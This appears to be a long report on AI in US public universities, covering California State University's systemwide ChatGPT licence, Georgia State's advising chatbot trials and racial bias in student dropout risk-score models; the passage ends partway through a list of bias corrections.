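Leslie Kennedy, an assistant vice chancellor, and Clark explained CSU's reasons in the LAist interview *Why did the CSU spend millions on ChatGPT amid a budget crisis?*. Some students and staff were paying $20 a month for the better version of ChatGPT, while others could not afford it. Access also differed between campuses. San Diego State had begun rolling out its own AI tools and other universities in the system were negotiating with suppliers, but some could afford neither. "We're not going to create a digital divide within our own system," Clark said.

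They also argue against waiting for a better budget year, because several cohorts of students, mostly of modest means, would graduate without skills that students elsewhere have. Clark expects AI tools to become as basic as the internet in every industry and believes employers already want graduates who can use them. Clark said the make-up of the student body also helped CSU negotiate, because it could tell suppliers that pricing its students out would add to the digital divide.

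CSU also says that personal accounts did not protect users' privacy or intellectual property as the systemwide contract does, and that the system would probably have spent more in total if several campuses had each made their own deal. It says the money for the 2025 contract came from one-time funds in the Chancellor's Office, not from the universities' budgets. One-time funds are poorly suited to paying professors' salaries, which recur every year.

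Zach Justus, who runs faculty development at Chico State, told NPR that without the licence CSU would be "systematically advantaging students with more financial resources". Sejal Daterao, a master's student at Cal State Long Beach, said a premium subscription would be hard to afford. Daterao was grateful for the account and uses it for research, summaries and practice quizzes.

The critics' first answer is that students need courses more than they need ChatGPT. Kevin Wehr, who chaired the faculty union's bargaining team, said CSU was cutting programmes, laying off faculty and making it harder to graduate, and that instead of spending money to fix this, "we're giving it to the richest technology companies in the world". Cancelled courses hurt some students more than others. If an evening class is cancelled, a student who works during the day may have to wait a year for the next one, while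 a full-time student can take the course at another time.

Critics also doubt that ChatGPT Edu is worth having. Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State, called it a version of a free chatbot with no special customisation. Her colleague Martha Kenney, who co-wrote the petition, argues that a general chatbot is a poor fit for a university, where work depends on evidence and cited sources. She thinks a tool that makes shortcuts easy is "cheating our students out of an education". Lincoln also says that giving everyone the product implies that CSU considers it safe, at a time when lawsuits in California allege that its use has led to suicide and psychological harm.

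Other students and faculty reject the premise that students must learn to use AI. They cite the environmental cost, the use of copyrighted work to train models, racial and gender bias, and the effect on jobs. In the autumn 2025 survey, 82 per cent of students worried about AI's effect on job security. Students who reject the premise would rather the university did not promote ChatGPT, even if everyone has equal access to it. Zinshteyn (2026) reported in *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* that faculty members also fear for their own jobs and in June 2026 were pressing for a rule to stop AI from replacing them.

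The argument that one-time funds covered ChatGPT has weakened since 2025. It was a fair answer for an 18-month contract, but $13 million a year for three years is a recurring expense, and CSU now says only that "systemwide resources" cover it. Critics make their strongest comparison when they cite courses and layoffs to argue that the money could have done more good elsewhere, but nobody has shown that CSU would have spent it on teaching if it had not bought ChatGPT.

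Both sides would probably agree that a poor student gains from getting an AI tool that a richer classmate already has, if the tool helps with learning and the student uses it. CSU's case depends on those two conditions, and both can be measured.

### What would show that the licence narrowed a gap

Giving every student a free account can still widen the gap in access if better-off students are more likely to use it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 per cent of better-off students and 5 per cent of poorer ones paid for an AI tool before the licence, a gap of 15 percentage points. If a fifth of the remaining students in each group start using the university's account, the shares with a full-featured tool rise to 36 and 24 per cent, and the gap falls to 12 points. If instead 30 per cent of the remaining better-off students and 15 per cent of the remaining poorer ones start using it,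 the shares rise to 44 and 19 per cent, and the gap grows to 25 points. The first thing to find out is therefore who uses the account.

In CSU's survey, which gives only overall results, most students who used ChatGPT used the free version, months after CSU had begun paying for a better one. Some may not have known about the university account, and others may have found the free version good enough. Distrust may also play a part, since student representatives from the campuses told Karroum they worried about what happens to data from the chatbot. Landon Block, a political science student at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo who avoids AI mainly on ethical and environmental grounds, told the Los Angeles Times (2026) that he had used the university account just once.

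Low take-up does little harm to equity if the students who stay with the free version are mostly better off, with paid tools of their own or no need for help, but if they are mostly working students with little time to read university emails, the licence is not reaching the students it was meant for. The survey could help show which is the case. Its online dashboard lets users view student responses by demographic group, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State students widely use AI but they mistrust the results* (2026), but the published summary does not break down account use by family income.

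The campuses' own records do not help much either. Administrators at Chico State can see only anonymous totals of daily active users and of messages sent to each model, according to the university's *ChatGPT Edu Frequently Asked Questions*. This protects students' privacy, but a university could still count how many Pell Grant recipients (low-income students who receive federal aid) and how many part-time students logged in during a term without reading their messages.

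The clearest evidence is on training, and it is discouraging. CalMatters found that by April 2026 only 0.7 per cent of students (about 3,300) and 16 per cent of faculty had completed CSU's voluntary AI training. Yet Piedmont Exedra reports that the autumn survey found more interest in formal training among first-generation students than among others, and more among Black, Hispanic and Latino students than among white students.

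Completing an online module is a strict test of whether students have learned to use AI, since some learn in class or from friends. But 67 per cent of students felt that their professors did not teach them to use AI effectively. CSU seems to have given the software to students who also wanted teaching and found the voluntary modules a poor substitute. When the system renewed the contract, Patrick Lenz, CSU's chief financial officer, promised more training and clearer guidance. A bill that Assemblymember Mike Fong introduced in February 2026 would require CSU to provide training on any AI product it deploys.

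Better evidence would come from tracking students' results. CSU began with 40,000 users and extended access to everyone in July 2025. If some campuses or courses got accounts before others, researchers could compare similar students with and without accounts before July 2025. They could check whether having an account affected supervised exam grades, or the share of students who returned the next year, more for poorer students than for others. Now that everyone has access, CSU has no comparison group within the system. It could still test additions to the program by offering, for example, a paid, in-person AI course to a randomly chosen half of the students who ask for it.

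In 2025 Clark said that CSU had hired a firm to devise measures of the contract's success, including learning outcomes, classroom use, administrative productivity and environmental impact. CSU then gave five reasons for renewing the contract: data privacy, continuity for existing users, price, a larger number of users, and further opportunities to explore AI. None of these is a measured benefit to students, and CSU lists measuring the effect on learning outcomes among its next steps.

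The jobs argument has the same weakness. CSU points out that California added more than 100,000 AI job postings in 2024, and OpenAI announced at the launch that CSU would connect students with apprenticeships in industries that use AI. The postings show that employers want AI skills. To show that the licence helps students gain those skills, CSU would have to compare the jobs and pay of graduates who used it with those of similar graduates who did not.

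### What students can take with them

The 2025 contract covered only current students and employees. Graduates lost access, and Cal State San Bernardino told alumni that they were not eligible. Cal State Fullerton's guidance also excluded continuing education students, even though the purchase was justified as a way to provide access. These students are often adults taking courses outside a regular degree, and they are among the non-traditional learners most likely to pay their own way.

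The renewal lets students keep their accounts for up to a year after graduation. That fits the jobs argument, since new graduates can use ChatGPT to write applications and prepare for interviews. But CSU describes the extra year as a benefit for graduates and doesn't mention students who leave without a degree. A student who stops for a year to earn money may need the account as much as a new graduate does, but by that description would not be entitled to keep it.

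CSU's explanation of the renewal does not cover what happens to a student's work when the year ends. The account may hold saved conversations, uploaded notes and custom chatbots, which users build by giving ChatGPT their own instructions and documents. A student can copy an essay in a minute, but two years of conversations in which the chatbot helped with statistics are much harder to move. Custom chatbots are probably the hardest. At the University of Colorado, which has the same product, users cannot share them outside their campus or university system, according to the university's *ChatGPT Edu soon to be available*.

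It is easier to move content into the university's version of ChatGPT than to move it out. Students and staff who had a personal ChatGPT account under their CSU email address had to transfer its contents to the university's version when ChatGPT prompted them at their next login. As a result, a student's private history from before 2025 is now in an account that ends with the university's contract or a year after graduation, whichever comes first. Students close to leaving are safest copying out anything worth keeping while the account still works.

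Graduates can buy their own subscription, but at the 2025 price it would cost $240 a year, starting when many are still looking for work. Better-off graduates will hardly notice the expense, so the gap that the licence was meant to remove can reappear after graduation.

### Depending on one supplier

CSU renewed partly because students and staff already used ChatGPT in their courses, research and daily work, and would have to start again with another supplier. This is reasonable, but it also means that 18 months of use became a reason for three more years. CSU has made it harder to switch by funding 63 faculty projects, with grants of $30,000 to $60,000 each, to rework courses with AI. Some of these courses will rely on features of ChatGPT, though others could use any chatbot.

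CSU can cancel each year, which gives it some protection against a bad product but less against a price rise when the three-year contract ends in 2029. If OpenAI then asked for the $8 a month that its closest rival quoted, CSU would have to find an extra $52 million a year or take the tool away from students who had come to depend on it. The students CSU bought it to help would be the ones who couldn't replace it.

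Suppliers can also change what a licence includes. According to UC Davis, when it renewed, the price fell by 40 per cent, but the new terms set daily usage limits and a weekly allowance of 100 credits for advanced models, extra image generation and coding help. This may well suit someone who asks a few questions a day, but a heavy user might prefer the old terms at the higher price.

CSU says its long-term strategy is to use several suppliers. It also has agreements with Adobe, Google and IBM, but its agreement with OpenAI is the largest. Buying a second chatbot for everyone would make it easier to switch but would cost more, so a system that is short of money has a reason to stay dependent on OpenAI.

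### The University of California's cheaper deal

The University of California (UC), the state's more selective, research-intensive public system, signed its own agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. The agreement runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 December 2027 and costs $1.2 million, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 employees. That is about $2 per person a year, a ninth of what CSU pays per person.

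UC seems to be buying less for its money. Melhado (2026), in *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT*, describes the deal as full access to ChatGPT Edu, but Faisal says the fee covers only the basic models and users must buy credits, at a 20 per cent discount, for more advanced ones. If Faisal is right, the two systems' prices are not comparable. UC's agreement also includes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, without its usual $10 monthly fee, AI workshops for staff, and help for career centres in teaching students to use AI in job applications.

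UC presented the deal partly as a way to lower its campuses' costs. Since June 2024, campuses had been able to buy ChatGPT under a common purchasing agreement (University of California, *OpenAI*, 2024), each paying for its own licences. UC still had no single AI product for everyone in September 2026, according to Farzan's *CSU went all-in on AI* (2026). The deal may save UC money because central buying can replace some of what the campuses were spending, but the saving depends on how many licences they cancel.

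UC makes the same equity argument as CSU. Its spokesperson said that students had uneven access to AI tools and that the agreement would help them regardless of their ability to pay. If the fee buys only basic models, it does little to make access more equal, because the free version of ChatGPT already offers roughly the same thing. The main gains would then be data protection and Codex, and only students with money, or in departments with money, could buy credits for the stronger models.

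UC faculty also made the same complaint about consultation. UC's Academic Council, which represents the faculty, learned of the plan on 21 October and asked for a delay on 30 October. Its chair, Susannah Scott, wrote that the faculty's representatives heard of the final decision one hour before the public announcement. She said that faculty members differed on the merits of the agreement but were united in their concern about how UC had made it. Three days before the announcement, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by failing to secure its models. The lawsuit adds to the risk for any university that relies on the company.

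In November 2026, UC and California's community colleges (the state's public two-year institutions) were both discussing expanding their own AI services to save money and avoid data security risks, according to LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). A system that runs its own service pays for computers and staff whether or not anyone logs in, so the cost per student who uses it falls as use rises. The same is true of a licence for everyone, as CSU's take-up shows.

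A college that owned its AI service could keep a former student's account open for five years, or let a student who transfers to a university take it along, without a supplier's permission. It would also have to maintain the service and keep its models nearly as good as commercial ones. If it fell behind, community college students would have a weaker tool than university students, and those who could afford a subscription would buy one.

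## Answering and advising students by chatbot: Georgia State University

Since 2016, Georgia State University, a public university in Atlanta, has used a chatbot that texts students about problems in their records, such as an unpaid bill or a missing form. The chatbot is much simpler than ChatGPT. California State University, by contrast, bought a general chatbot and left students to find uses for it. Georgia State has more than 52,000 undergraduates, about 53 per cent of whom receive Pell Grants, according to *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have tested the chatbot there in five randomised trials, and a sixth trial tested human advisers who worked with software alerts.

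Georgia State lost $40 million in state funding between 2008 and 2012, according to Hispanic Outlook. It still doubled its number of advisers, because students who stay enrolled keep paying fees. The chatbot came later and supplemented the advisers rather than replacing them. It made advising more efficient by contacting thousands of students whom nobody had time to call.

### How the chatbot works

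Georgia State named the chatbot Pounce, after its mascot, and runs it on software from the company Mainstay. In 2016, admissions staff loaded it with answers to about 250 common questions. When a student texts a question, the software immediately sends the stored answer most likely to match. If no answer is likely enough to fit, it emails the question to a staff member, then texts the reply to the student and saves it for future use. By the end of the first summer, Pounce had more than a thousand stored answers.

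Pounce only selects from stored answers, so it cannot invent a deadline, but it can pick the wrong answer. In an early test in a government course, it often answered questions about coursework deadlines as if they were about university deadlines.

Most of the messages go from the university to the student. Page, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Conditions under which college students can be responsive to text-based nudging*, report that in 2018–19 a typical student in one trial received 57 messages planned in advance and sent back about three, only one of them an open question. The software checks the university's records before it sends many of these messages, so only students who have not filed the federal aid form (the FAFSA) get a reminder to file it. A typical message states a problem and its consequence, such as an unpaid balance that will block registration, and explains how to fix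 it.

People take over when a problem is complicated. If a student had several holds on their account, the chatbot team wrote first about the one most likely to need a conversation with staff. In the courses that used the chatbot, a teaching assistant also read its replies every day. One student texted that the university had dropped them from the course for not paying tuition. The chatbot correctly sent a link to the student finance office. The teaching assistant then added that the professor could give them access to the online textbook while the student sorted out the payment.

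Text messages travel over the ordinary mobile network, so students can receive them on any phone with a signal, without a laptop, home broadband, an app or a data allowance. This removes much of the first level of the digital divide for receiving a reminder, but not for acting on it, because the link usually leads to a website and a long form.

Students also need an American mobile number and must agree to receive texts. In 2016 these conditions excluded roughly a fifth of admitted students. About 86 per cent of new students now agree. The trials cover only students who agreed, so they provide no evidence about the others, who may include students whose number changes whenever they can't pay the phone bill.

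### Admitted students who never arrive

Some students who accept a place at an American university in spring do not start classes in autumn. Researchers call this summer melt. It affects an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of those who intend to go to college, and is more common among low-income and first-generation students. Georgia State's rate had been as high as 18 per cent.

The first trial of the chatbot, in 2016, covered 7,489 students admitted to Georgia State. Half of them, chosen at random, got its messages from April to August, and the rest got the usual communications. Among the 1,948 who had already committed to Georgia State, 84.6 per cent of the comparison group enrolled. Page and colleagues, two of whom ran the trial, report that the messages raised that share by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth of the students the university would otherwise have lost. The chatbot made essentially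 no difference to the 5,541 who had not committed, many of whom probably had other plans.

The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to more than 6 points. If it was 3.3 points, the chatbot would bring in about 116 more students in an intake of 3,500. About 46 of them would otherwise have gone to a two-year college, and about 70 would not have enrolled anywhere.

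About a third of the students in the trial were first-generation. The chatbot seemed to help them more than other students with the financial aid process, but its effect on enrollment was about the same for both groups. On this evidence, it brought more first-generation students to university without clearly narrowing the gap between them and other students.

Some of the effect came from increased borrowing. Among committed students, about 45 per cent of the comparison group accepted a student loan, and the messages raised that share by 5.5 points. A loan may be the only way a poor student can enrol, and it is usually worthwhile for those who graduate, but students who leave early have debt without a degree.

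### Enrolled students and their paperwork

Georgia State then tried the chatbot on students who were already enrolled. One trial followed 13,656 students on the main Atlanta campus in 2018–19, and another followed 11,561 at Perimeter College, the university's two-year campuses, in 2020–21. The Perimeter students were closer to the non-traditional learners that most such research leaves out. Their average age was about 23, 57 per cent qualified for a Pell Grant, and they had much weaker school grades than the Atlanta students.

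The table gives the main results from Page and colleagues. Some rows cover only the few hundred students who had the problem in question.

| Task | Campus | Done without the messages | Gain with the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an overdue balance early in the autumn | Atlanta | 22% | 7 to 9 points |
| Clear a registration hold in the autumn | Atlanta | 37% | about 8 points |
| Complete a required check on the aid form | Perimeter | 22% | about 8 points |
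| File the aid form by the end of the year | Atlanta | 59% | about 3 points |
| File the aid form by the end of the year | Perimeter | 47% | about 2 points |
| Register for the next academic year | Atlanta | about two-thirds | about 3 points |
| Register for the next academic year | Perimeter | 28% | about 2 points |

The effects were largest where a student faced a specific problem with a quick penalty. General encouragement to see an adviser, go to tutoring or attend a careers event mostly had no effect. Part of the benefit was that more of the Atlanta students had registered by mid-April, which matters to a student with a job or children who needs to get into the only evening section before it fills up.

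Yet the chatbot had no effect on grades, credits earned or whether students were still enrolled (or had graduated) the following autumn, even though more of them had registered for the next year. In Fierce Network's *AI-enabled chatbot can boost academic outcomes*, Lindsey Fifield of Georgia State credited the chatbot with a rise of about 3 per cent in persistence, or 1,300 students who might not otherwise have graduated. The published trial supports a rise of that size in registration, but not in persistence or graduation.

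### Why large messaging campaigns failed

Texts cost almost nothing to send, so several organisations tried running one service for a whole state or country to remind students to file the federal aid form. Bird and other economists tested such campaigns in *Nudging at Scale* (2021), and Page and colleagues describe the results of these large efforts as modest to nil.

Bird's group pointed to the sender, a central body with which the students had no connection, and concluded that such campaigns have to spread institution by institution. In another pair of experiments, reminders from a student's own school counsellor worked, while those from the College Board, which runs the SAT entrance test, were less promising. Students also tend to opt out more when they hardly know the sender.

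Georgia State's student records probably mattered as much as its name. The organizers of a national campaign cannot see that a particular student owes $300 and will lose their place on Friday. Page and colleagues note that their trials did not test these two explanations separately, since every message came from the university and many drew on its data.

If they are right, the cheapest version of the chatbot doesn't work. An effective one needs student records that different offices share and staff who keep the messages accurate. Colleges with little money are the least likely to have either, so the chatbot could widen the gap between Georgia State and poorer colleges.

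### A chatbot inside a course

The chatbot for enrolled students did not change their grades, probably in part because its messages had little to do with coursework. Georgia State therefore built a version for two large online courses, introductory government and microeconomics, in which many students fail or withdraw. Both courses are asynchronous, meaning students work in their own time, so they resemble distance learning more than a lecture course does.

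Meyer and colleagues randomly assigned 1,568 government students between autumn 2021 and autumn 2022, and 915 microeconomics students in 2022–23. Half received two or three texts a week from a course chatbot about deadlines, missing work and tutoring, sometimes signed by the teaching assistant. The others got the usual emails. Everyone already received messages from the university-wide chatbot, so the trial measured only the added effect of the course chatbot.

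Sixty-one per cent of the comparison group earned an A or a B, and the course messages raised that share by 4 percentage points. The messages did not significantly reduce the overall share of students who failed, withdrew or got a D. In microeconomics, the messages raised women's final marks by 7 points out of 100 but did not raise men's. Nobody had predicted this difference, and women and men had been doing about equally well before.

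About a quarter of the government students and a fifth of the microeconomics students were first-generation. After an early version of the government trial, Campus Technology's *Virtual TA Boosts Student Success at Georgia State University* (2022) and other reports described a marked benefit, and first-generation students seemed to have gained most. In the larger trial, their estimated gain was still bigger than other students', but the difference could easily be due to chance.

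Final marks rose significantly among students who did not qualify for Pell Grants, which are for lower-income students, but not among those who did. The two groups also differed significantly on three measures of course results. Meyer and colleagues ran 42 such comparisons between groups and found five significant differences, where chance alone would produce about two. They conclude that the chatbot did not affect different groups in substantially different ways. That is a fair reading, but the trial gives no sign that the chatbot helped poorer students more. The chatbot raised marks mainly in the middle of the class and among the very best students, not near the bottom, where students were most at risk of failing.

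The improvement didn't extend to students' marks in their other courses or to their enrolment in the subject the next term. The messages seem to have got students to do specific things, such as attending tutoring (up by about 2 points from a very low level), without teaching them to organise their own work. A reminder service in every course might still be worth having for a working student who takes one online course at a time.

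### Advisers with software: the MAAPS trial

Chatbots handle short exchanges. A much larger trial, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), tested human advisers supported by software. It began in 2016 at 11 large public universities, led by Georgia State and including Arizona State and Ohio State. Evaluators from the non-profit research organisation Ithaka S+R randomly assigned 10,489 low-income or first-generation students to receive either ordinary advising alone or ordinary advising plus a MAAPS adviser.

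Most MAAPS advisers started with 150 students or fewer, far below the usual load. They reviewed each student's degree plan regularly, received alerts from software when a student went off course, and contacted the student without waiting to hear from them. (The alerts relied partly on risk scores, estimates from past students' records of who is likely to fail or leave, which raise problems of their own.)

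*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports that 70 per cent of both groups had graduated after six years. First-generation students with a MAAPS adviser were 2 percentage points less likely than those without one to have graduated or still be enrolled, though the difference may be due to chance. This measure counts students who have cut back to a single course or are taking a term off as having left, which matters for non-traditional learners.

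Georgia State was the exception, with a graduation rate of 68 per cent among students with a MAAPS adviser and 61 per cent in the comparison group. Although the software did not use race, the difference was much larger among Black students (70 per cent against 55) than among all others (69 per cent against 68).

Rossman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how each university carried out the plan:

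- At eight of the others, students kept an adviser in their department and got the MAAPS adviser as an extra. Some students did not know whom to ask, and some departmental advisers doubted that the newcomers were needed. At Georgia State, which already had one central advising office, the MAAPS adviser was the student's only adviser.
- Several universities had no working alert system at first, or had one that left advisers to search the data themselves.
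- Six lost advisers or other project staff by the end of the second year, and caseloads rose well above 150.
- The ten others stopped after three years, while Georgia State carried on. The pandemic then disrupted advising everywhere.

Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere, so the evaluators credit the quality of its alerts and support services. That explanation is plausible, but they developed it after seeing the results. Even if the advising had no effect anywhere, there is also about an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the 11 universities in the trial would show a difference, positive or negative, as statistically strong as Georgia State's.

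Luck is a less likely explanation because the effect at Georgia State was significantly larger than at the other ten universities, and its students were already ahead after four years. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that by then they had grades 0.16 points higher on average and six more credits than the comparison group. Ithaka S+R's *Four Years Later* found no effect on graduation at any of the universities at that point.

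The large gain among Black students is harder to explain. The evaluators attribute it partly to Black students having about 10 per cent more contact with their advisers than other students. That difference seems too small to explain a gain of 15 points, compared with 1 point for other students. Black students in the comparison group were also much less likely to graduate than the rest, so good advising had more room to help them.

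Schechtman's team also studied the advisers, five in all and three at any one time, who held 5,269 meetings with about 520 students. The team estimates that two-thirds of the steps the advisers took, such as a change of timetable or a referral, plausibly drew on knowledge the software lacked. In their notes, the advisers mentioned money trouble, family circumstances and career plans. The statistical test can rule out that a step drew on such knowledge, but it cannot prove that an adviser used it well.

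### What it cost and what students brought in

Georgia State spent most of its money on people. *More Frequent, Intensive Advising Cranks up Student Engagement* (Schaffhauser, 2018) reports that the university added 42 advisers at a cost of $2 million a year. *Advisement GPS* (2014), a university document, describes a central office that opened in January 2013 with almost 70 advisers for 24,000 undergraduates, or roughly 340 students each. If those advisers include the 42 new ones, each adviser previously had about 860 students.

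Two million dollars spread over 24,000 students is about $83 each. *Turning More Tassels*, a study by the consultancy BCG of advising reforms at Georgia State and three other institutions, similarly puts the extra cost at under $100 per student a year, mostly for advisers rather than technology. BCG chose institutions with a record of success, so a typical university would probably get weaker graduation results.

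The chatbot is cheaper still. At the time of the first trial, the software cost $7 to $15 per student a year, or at most about $53,000 for a whole intake, whereas earlier summer programmes that relied on counsellors cost $100 to $200 per student. The software fee excludes staff, however, and the chatbot for enrolled students in Atlanta needed three full-time employees in its first year. Assuming each cost $60,000, staffing came to about $26 for each student who received messages, more than the software. The cost per student falls quickly as the service grows, and Georgia State hired no extra staff when it extended the chatbot to Perimeter.

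MAAPS advising cost much more than the chatbot. At the same assumed salary, three advisers for about 500 students cost $360 per student a year, before subtracting the cost of the ordinary advising they replaced. A university short of money will find the chatbot far more attractive, although at Georgia State only MAAPS advising raised graduation rates in a trial.

Timothy Renick, who led the university's work on retention, has said that each extra 1 per cent of students retained is worth $3 million. The Education Writers Association attributes this money to tuition alone, while Hispanic Outlook quotes Renick calling it state revenue. Either way, the 42 advisers would cover their cost if they raised retention by two-thirds of a percentage point.

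The National Institute for Student Success (NISS), Georgia State's own institute, helps other universities copy Georgia State's methods. Its *Why Success Initiatives Are Smart Business* (2026) puts the return at about eight dollars in new tuition and fees for every recurring dollar Georgia State spends on new student support. NISS also reports that the public universities in Georgia that worked with it between 2021 and 2025 raised retention by an average of 10.2 points and now collect $79 million more a year in tuition and fees.

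These before-and-after comparisons come from an organisation with an interest in the answer, and they begin during the pandemic, when some recovery was likely anyway. The trials had more mixed results. For the summer chatbot, 116 more students at the American average of $7,459 in net tuition per student would bring in about $865,000 a year, far more than the software costs, though some of that money would otherwise have gone to two-year colleges. The chatbot for enrolled students did not raise persistence, so it brought in no measurable extra fees. The university also gains tuition when a student stays for a third year and then leaves, but that student has paid more and still has no degree.

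### Graduation gaps over time

Georgia State is better known for its graduation figures than for its chatbot trials. According to Schaffhauser, by 2018 its graduation rate had risen by more than 20 percentage points in just over a decade, and Black and Hispanic students were graduating at rates similar to or higher than those of white students. Few large universities have had similar results, and Georgia State achieved them while the state was cutting funds.

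The figures alone cannot show that advising or software caused the change, because Georgia State made many other changes at the same time. Ithaka S+R's *Building a Pathway to Student Success at Georgia State University* lists small grants from 2008 for students who had lost a state scholarship, and others from 2011 that helped 4,200 students near graduation who owed small sums. The alert system and the doubling of advisers came in 2012, so a student who stayed enrolled in 2013 might have had a grant, a new adviser and an alert. The mix of students and the difficulty of courses may also have changed over ten years.

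In the MAAPS trial, the comparison group of low-income and first-generation students received ordinary Georgia State advising. They started in 2016, and within six years 55 per cent of the Black students had graduated, compared with 68 per cent of the others. This 13-point gap casts doubt on the claim that the university had already closed its racial gap, although the others were not all white and the trial counted degrees from any university. There was no gap among the students with MAAPS advisers.

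### Chatbots built on newer models

Much of this evidence is old for AI, and every chatbot trial described here tested a system that picks stored answers. Today's models could answer many questions that Pounce had to pass to staff, but answering questions was the part of the service that students used least. Most of the messages were reminders, which were useful because they drew on information about each student's unpaid bill or missing form. A generative chatbot without access to those records could not identify which students to remind.

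A newer model could change the results if it got students to ask more questions. In the courses, about half of the students who received messages never replied. Those who did reply earned higher marks, but they may already have been more motivated.

NISS's *Chatbot Launch* announces randomised follow-up trials of chatbots in mathematics courses at Georgia State and the University of Central Florida, which will run until 2027. UMBC (2026), a public university in Maryland, reported in November that its graduate Catherine Mata, who worked on the course trials, had also co-written a study of more than four years of chatbot use at a large urban public university. Georgia State has meanwhile made the chatbot a standard part of the two courses in the trial.

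Whether a newer chatbot could take over some of the advisers' work depends on what students would tell it. The MAAPS advisers learned about money trouble and family circumstances because students talked to them, often over several years. A generative chatbot can ask the same questions, but Georgia State has tested Pounce only alongside advisers.

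## Choosing which students get help: risk scores at public universities

Georgia State's advisers worked partly from risk scores, and many other public universities use similar software. Advisers who cannot contact everyone start with the students who have the worst scores. If the software makes more mistakes about some groups than others, advisers will spend time on the wrong students more often in those groups.

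### How a score is made and what it saves

To make a risk score, a university marks each past student in its records as having succeeded or not. A computer program then finds which facts about those students, such as school grades, age and subject, went with each result. It uses those patterns to estimate each current student's chance of success.

Centennial College, a public college in Ontario, has a risk-scoring system. McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, rebuilt it from the college's data and design documents. They used 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019 and 45 facts known about each student on arrival. The system ranks students by their estimated chance of success and labels the bottom 23 per cent high risk, the next 27 per cent medium risk and the rest low risk. These shares are fixed, so 23 per cent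 of students are labelled high risk even in a year when nearly everyone does well. About a fifth of the students labelled high risk by the rebuilt system went on to succeed.

*This is not a data problem* (2024), an earlier study of Centennial, reports that the college updates the scores every semester and that advisers see the results in the software they use to manage their students.

The software saves advisers time by identifying which students to call. An adviser at a large public university may have 400 students or more, according to The EDU Ledger's *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble*. If each contact takes half an hour, reaching all 400 takes 200 hours, or five full working weeks. If the software rates 23 per cent of them as high-risk, contacting those 92 students takes 46 hours. Centennial introduced its system partly for financial reasons, during funding cuts and a tuition freeze.

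A risk score measures how closely a student resembles people who left, not how much a phone call would help. Scores also depend on the definition of success. Centennial counts students as unsuccessful if they fail, withdraw, transfer elsewhere or take longer than the programme allows. That includes students who move to a university to finish a degree and part-time students who run over the time limit. The system then rates later students like them as risks.

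### The Markup's investigation

In March 2021 Todd Feathers of The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, reported that major universities were using race to predict which students would drop out. More than 500 universities and colleges used the software, Navigate, from the education company EAB. Feathers obtained documents on how its models worked and risk data from four large public universities. EAB trained each university's model on at least two years of that university's records, and sometimes on ten or more.

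*Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (The Markup, 2021) covers seven public universities: Texas A&M, Texas Tech, Houston, Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, South Dakota State and Kansas State. At nearly all the universities The Markup examined, the models used race, and at several it was a "high impact predictor", one of the variables with the most influence on the score. The software rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of White students. That ratio alone does not prove that the scores were wrong, since it depends on how many students in each group actually left.

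The use of the scores was at least as worrying as their content. Navigate showed advisers whether a student was at high, moderate or low risk of dropping out of their chosen subject, and a feature called Major Explorer showed how that risk might fall if the student switched. Few advisers had learned how EAB calculated the scores or how to interpret them, and at several universities, including Texas A&M, administrators did not know that race was a variable. Experts told The Markup that Black students would probably end up leaving science, mathematics and engineering as a result, though they based this on the tool's design and not on counts of students who had changed subject.

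EAB had marketed the software to universities short of money as a way to direct help to the students who needed it most and avoid the cost of recruiting replacements for those who left. After the story, EAB said its clients had differing views on demographic data and that it was reviewing the matter with them. Texas A&M took the scores off advisers' screens and asked EAB for models without race. Houston changed nothing. At Massachusetts Amherst, some staff could no longer see the scores, but at least one professor still could, and the university would not say whether it had changed anything. The other four did not answer The Markup's questions.

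### What has changed since 2021

Georgia State, which built its system with EAB, now describes much tighter limits on its scores. Timothy Renick told The EDU Ledger in 2026 that the scores are based on majors, credit hours, grades, academic progress and eligibility for financial aid, and leave out race, economic background and postcode. He said the university never uses a score to keep a student out of a competitive subject such as nursing. The system sends more than 100,000 alerts a year, each to the student's adviser, who decides what to do.

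EAB is now selling a more automated assistant, which it says detects a student's difficulty and "launches the right next step autonomously". This would save more staff time than giving advisers a list, but advisers would lose the chance to spot a mistaken score before the software acts on it. Schechtman and colleagues found that advisers at Georgia State often seemed to act on information the software did not have.

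Removing race from a model is only a partial fix. Iris Palmer, who studies these systems at the think tank New America, told The Markup that a model can infer race from other data, such as postcode, high school and family income. Research on community colleges in Virginia, which tested models with and without race, supports this.

### Which students the models get wrong, by race

The most detailed American figures come from *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023; published in *AERA Open* in 2024). The team used national survey data on 15,244 people who were in tenth grade (aged about 15 or 16) in 2002 and later attended a four-year college. They trained four common types of model to predict who would have a bachelor's degree eight years after the normal end of high school, using 27 facts about each person, such as grades and family background. They trained the models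 on 80 per cent of the students and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 30 random splits. On average the models were right 77 per cent of the time.

The mistakes differed by group. The table shows the results for one of the four types, a random forest, which combines many simple decision rules.

| Group | Finished, but the model predicted failure | Did not finish, but the model predicted success |
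|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |

The model was too pessimistic about Black and Hispanic students and too optimistic about White and Asian ones. The team then tried four corrections:

- Giving more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups barely helped.
- Altering other facts, such as native language, so that they revealed less about race helped Black students most.
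- Building a fairness rule into the training reduced the gaps more than any other method.
- Training a second model to correct the first raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points and narrowed the gaps in error rates, but not the gap in how often the model predicted success.

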